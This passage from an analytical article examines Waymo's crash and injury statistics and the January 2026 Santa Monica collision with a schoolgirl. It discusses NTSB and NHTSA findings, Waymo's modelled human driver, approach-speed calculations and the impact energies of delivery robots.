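The share of serious injuries also depends on the mix of crashes. At the human rate, Waymo would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but it had 15. It would have had 169 rear-end injury crashes, but it had 88. A fleet that avoids most intersection crashes could have a lower share of serious injuries even if it brakes no better than a person in the crashes that remain.

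Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes were front-to-rear collisions. The company does not state on the page how often its taxi was the vehicle in front. If it usually was, many of the injuries happened because another driver failed to stop in time, and harder braking by the taxi would not have prevented them.

Waymo also publishes a more direct measure of severity, the change in a vehicle's speed during the impact. In 41% of its reported crashes, no vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph, which usually means dents and scratches. But Waymo doesn't think a comparable figure for human drivers can be estimated with much certainty. The measure also leaves out pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, whose injuries can be severe even when the car's speed barely changes. A two-tonne car that hits a 30-kilogram child at 14 mph slows by only about 0.2 mph.

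For pedestrians, the page gives only the number of injury crashes, which was 7, compared with the 93 expected at the human rate. This is strong evidence of fewer injuries, but the page doesn't give the taxi's speed at impact in any of the crashes.

### A collision near a school in Santa Monica

One collision with a pedestrian is much better documented. At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a Waymo car dropped off its passenger in front of an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, and turned left into 24th Street. Five cars were queuing in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one and hurried between it and the large SUV ahead into the Waymo's path. The Waymo braked, but the right side of its front hit her. She fell, then walked to the kerb.

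This sequence comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents. The board had video from the car and from a school security camera. It reports that the car was traveling at 17 mph before braking, but does not give its speed at impact.

The impact speed comes from Waymo. The company's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), published five days after the collision, reports that the car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Waymo's crash report to the regulator, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), lists a speed of 6 mph. Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026) repeats the company's figures and attributes them to Waymo. None of these sources independently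 confirms the impact speed, which matters more for the girl's injuries than the car's speed before braking.

According to Axios, the police said that first responders examined the girl and reported no injuries, but Waymo later reported minor injuries to the regulator. The NTSB also lists minor injuries that did not require an ambulance. A database built from police records might therefore have missed this injury, which is included in one built from company reports.

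According to Waymo's computer model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. A car moving at 6 mph has 18% of the kinetic energy it has at 14 mph, so if both figures are right, the braking made the impact much milder.

### The modelled human driver

Waymo described its model as peer-reviewed but did not name it. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on automated vehicle safety, thinks it is something like NIEON, which stands for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". Waymo's *Benchmarking AV safety* (2022) announced two peer-reviewed papers on comparing its vehicles with human drivers, one of them about response times.

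NIEON represents a driver who is sober and never looks away from the road. In *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), the modelled driver's response time depends on how surprising the other person's behaviour is. Once the driver responds, deceleration increases at a constant rate until it reaches a maximum.

NIEON, the modelled human driver, is in some ways a demanding standard. It is always attentive, and Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) point out in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* that no real driver is. Their software also tries braking, swerving left and swerving right, and gives the modelled driver whichever turns out best. In reconstructions of fatal crashes where a driver had to respond to someone else's mistake, NIEON prevented 84% of the risk of serious injury. But Kusano and colleagues, who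 all work for Waymo, acknowledge that the model relies on simplifying assumptions and that applying it to some situations takes expert judgment.

Small differences in those assumptions can change the result a lot. Suppose the Waymo and the modelled human driver both brake at 8 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road. The human would hit the girl at 14 mph, rather than the Waymo's 6, if they started braking about a quarter of a second later than the Waymo. If they started a tenth of a second sooner than that, the impact speed would be about 12 mph. If they started a tenth of a second later, it would be about 16 mph.

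Reviewers of the original papers could judge the method but did not check how Waymo applied it to this collision. To check this, an outside engineer would need to know when the girl first became visible, how the car's speed changed from moment to moment, and what response time and braking force Waymo assumed for the human driver. Missy Cummings, who used to advise the regulator and now works at George Mason University, called for Waymo to release the video. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), she says it would show what the girl was doing before emerging.

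### Approach speed

A more basic problem is that the modelled human encounters the girl in "the same situation", which presumably includes driving at 17 mph. NIEON models how a person responds to danger, and Kusano and colleagues use it only for urgent manoeuvres after someone else does something surprising, so it can't show whether the driver should already have been going more slowly.

Koopman makes this objection in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*. He argues that a child appearing between stopped cars is an ordinary event at school drop-off, and that a careful driver would slow down before seeing one. He applies the same argument to a robotaxi from another company, Zoox, which hit a car door as a driver was opening it. Zoox called the contact unavoidable, but Koopman suggests that a careful driver who saw somebody in a newly parked car might have slowed or moved over.

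Both collisions may have been unavoidable once the danger was visible. If so, each car was by then in an inevitable collision state, like the robot at the blind corner, and the useful question is whether the car could have avoided entering that state.

Waymo's figures allow a rough estimate of the speed from which the car could have stopped in time. With constant deceleration, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount over the same distance. Braking from 17 to 6 mph lowers the square by 253, and the square root of 253 is 15.9. A car that began braking at the same spot and just as hard, but from 15.9 mph, would have stopped as it reached the girl. From 15 mph, it would have stopped about a third of a metre short of her.

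A slower approach can also make up for slower reactions. A modelled human driver who takes one second to respond and brakes as hard as in the earlier calculation hits the girl at 14 mph when approaching at 17 mph, but stops in time when approaching at 13 mph. These calculations keep the girl's position fixed, but a slower car would have reached her a moment later. Since she had already crossed most of the car's width, she might have been out of its way by then.

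The speed limit alone doesn't determine how cautious the car should have been. According to the NTSB, the collision happened in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet (12 metres) past the end of a 15 mph zone. Newton, in *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary*, infers that the car was probably speeding moments earlier. That is possible, but if the car braked as hard as assumed here, it had about 9 metres after the slower zone to go from 15 to 17 mph, which would have required only gentle acceleration. Newton also says the board found no evidence of speeding, but the board's online account contains no such finding.

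Riggs, a University of San Francisco researcher, says in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* that Waymo's cars keep to the speed limit, unlike many people in school zones, and that a faster collision would have been much more severe. So the Waymo may have done better than a typical driver on that street but worse than a careful one. The 14 mph figure doesn't describe either driver, because it assumes perfect attention and the car's own choice of speed.

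### The investigations

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety, opened a preliminary evaluation on 28 January. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the evaluation covers an estimated 3,067 vehicles and examines whether the car was appropriately cautious so close to a school at drop-off time. The agency also plans to review how the software is meant to behave in and around school zones, including whether it keeps to speed limits, and what the car did after the impact.

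When the NTSB published its account on 3 March, it was still investigating every aspect of the collision and had not determined a probable cause. *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (Chen, 2026) mentions the Santa Monica case in November without reporting that NHTSA had closed it.

### Slow impacts and small robots

Six miles per hour is about 2.7 metres per second, a jogging pace. The girl had only minor injuries, but the impact knocked her over, and in the crash tests with dummies, falls were often more dangerous than the impact. If she had landed on her head, slowing to 6 mph might not have protected her.

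A pavement delivery robot is not necessarily harmless, even though it is much lighter than a car. A two-tonne car travelling at 6 mph puts at most 106 joules into an impact with a free-standing 30-kilogram child. A 60-kilogram robot at the same speed puts in 72 joules, about two thirds as much, with about 3% of the car's mass.

A legal cap on speed protects this child better than a cap on weight, as long as she is not running towards the robot. At 6 km/h, the legal limit for powered wheelchairs in most of Europe and Japan, the same robot would deliver at most 28 joules. At 6 mph (9.7 km/h) and half the weight, it would deliver up to 54 joules.

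However, a cap cannot prevent every kind of harm. A robot that stops across a narrow pavement may leave a wheelchair user no way past except the road, and somebody with poor eyesight may trip over it. Even a bump too weak to bruise anyone can damage a mobility aid that its owner needs to get home. A speed-weighted penalty would give these harms almost no weight.

Waymo's crash rates don't help estimate how often such incidents happen, because its taxis drive on roads, where they seldom share a narrow space with people on foot. A rate per mile would also mean something different for a delivery robot, which may spend its whole working day among pedestrians. Ten miles at walking pace take several hours and may involve hundreds of close passes.

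### Gaps in the records

Crash records and injury rates also leave out dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash, even if a car passes close to a child. Chen reports that NHTSA is investigating whether Waymo's cars still drive past the stop signs on school buses after a 2025 software recall meant to prevent this. Koopman quotes the company as saying that the earlier incidents involved no collisions.

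Conversely, a method that ignores fault could count a death against a Waymo taxi even though its software may have had no chance to prevent it. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a car in Dallas struck a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, and he died. Dallas is not among the areas in Waymo's comparison, but a similar death in one of those areas could be counted this way.

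The records also do not show why a car braked. Waymo's statement and crash report on the Santa Monica case both describe hard braking, but neither indicates whether a learned collision predictor, a hand-written rule or a combination of the two triggered it. The outcome is therefore not evidence for any of these designs.

Even a full description of the software might not settle it, because both a planner with a speed-weighted penalty and a simple emergency-braking rule would probably have braked as hard as possible with a child directly ahead and too little time to steer around her. The two designs would have differed more in the seconds before she appeared. A predictor trained on school streets might have raised the collision probability beside a queue of stopped cars and slowed the taxi early, whereas an emergency rule would not have braked until it detected her. To find out what the Waymo's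 software did in those seconds, investigators would need its log of the plans it considered and the risk it assigned to each.
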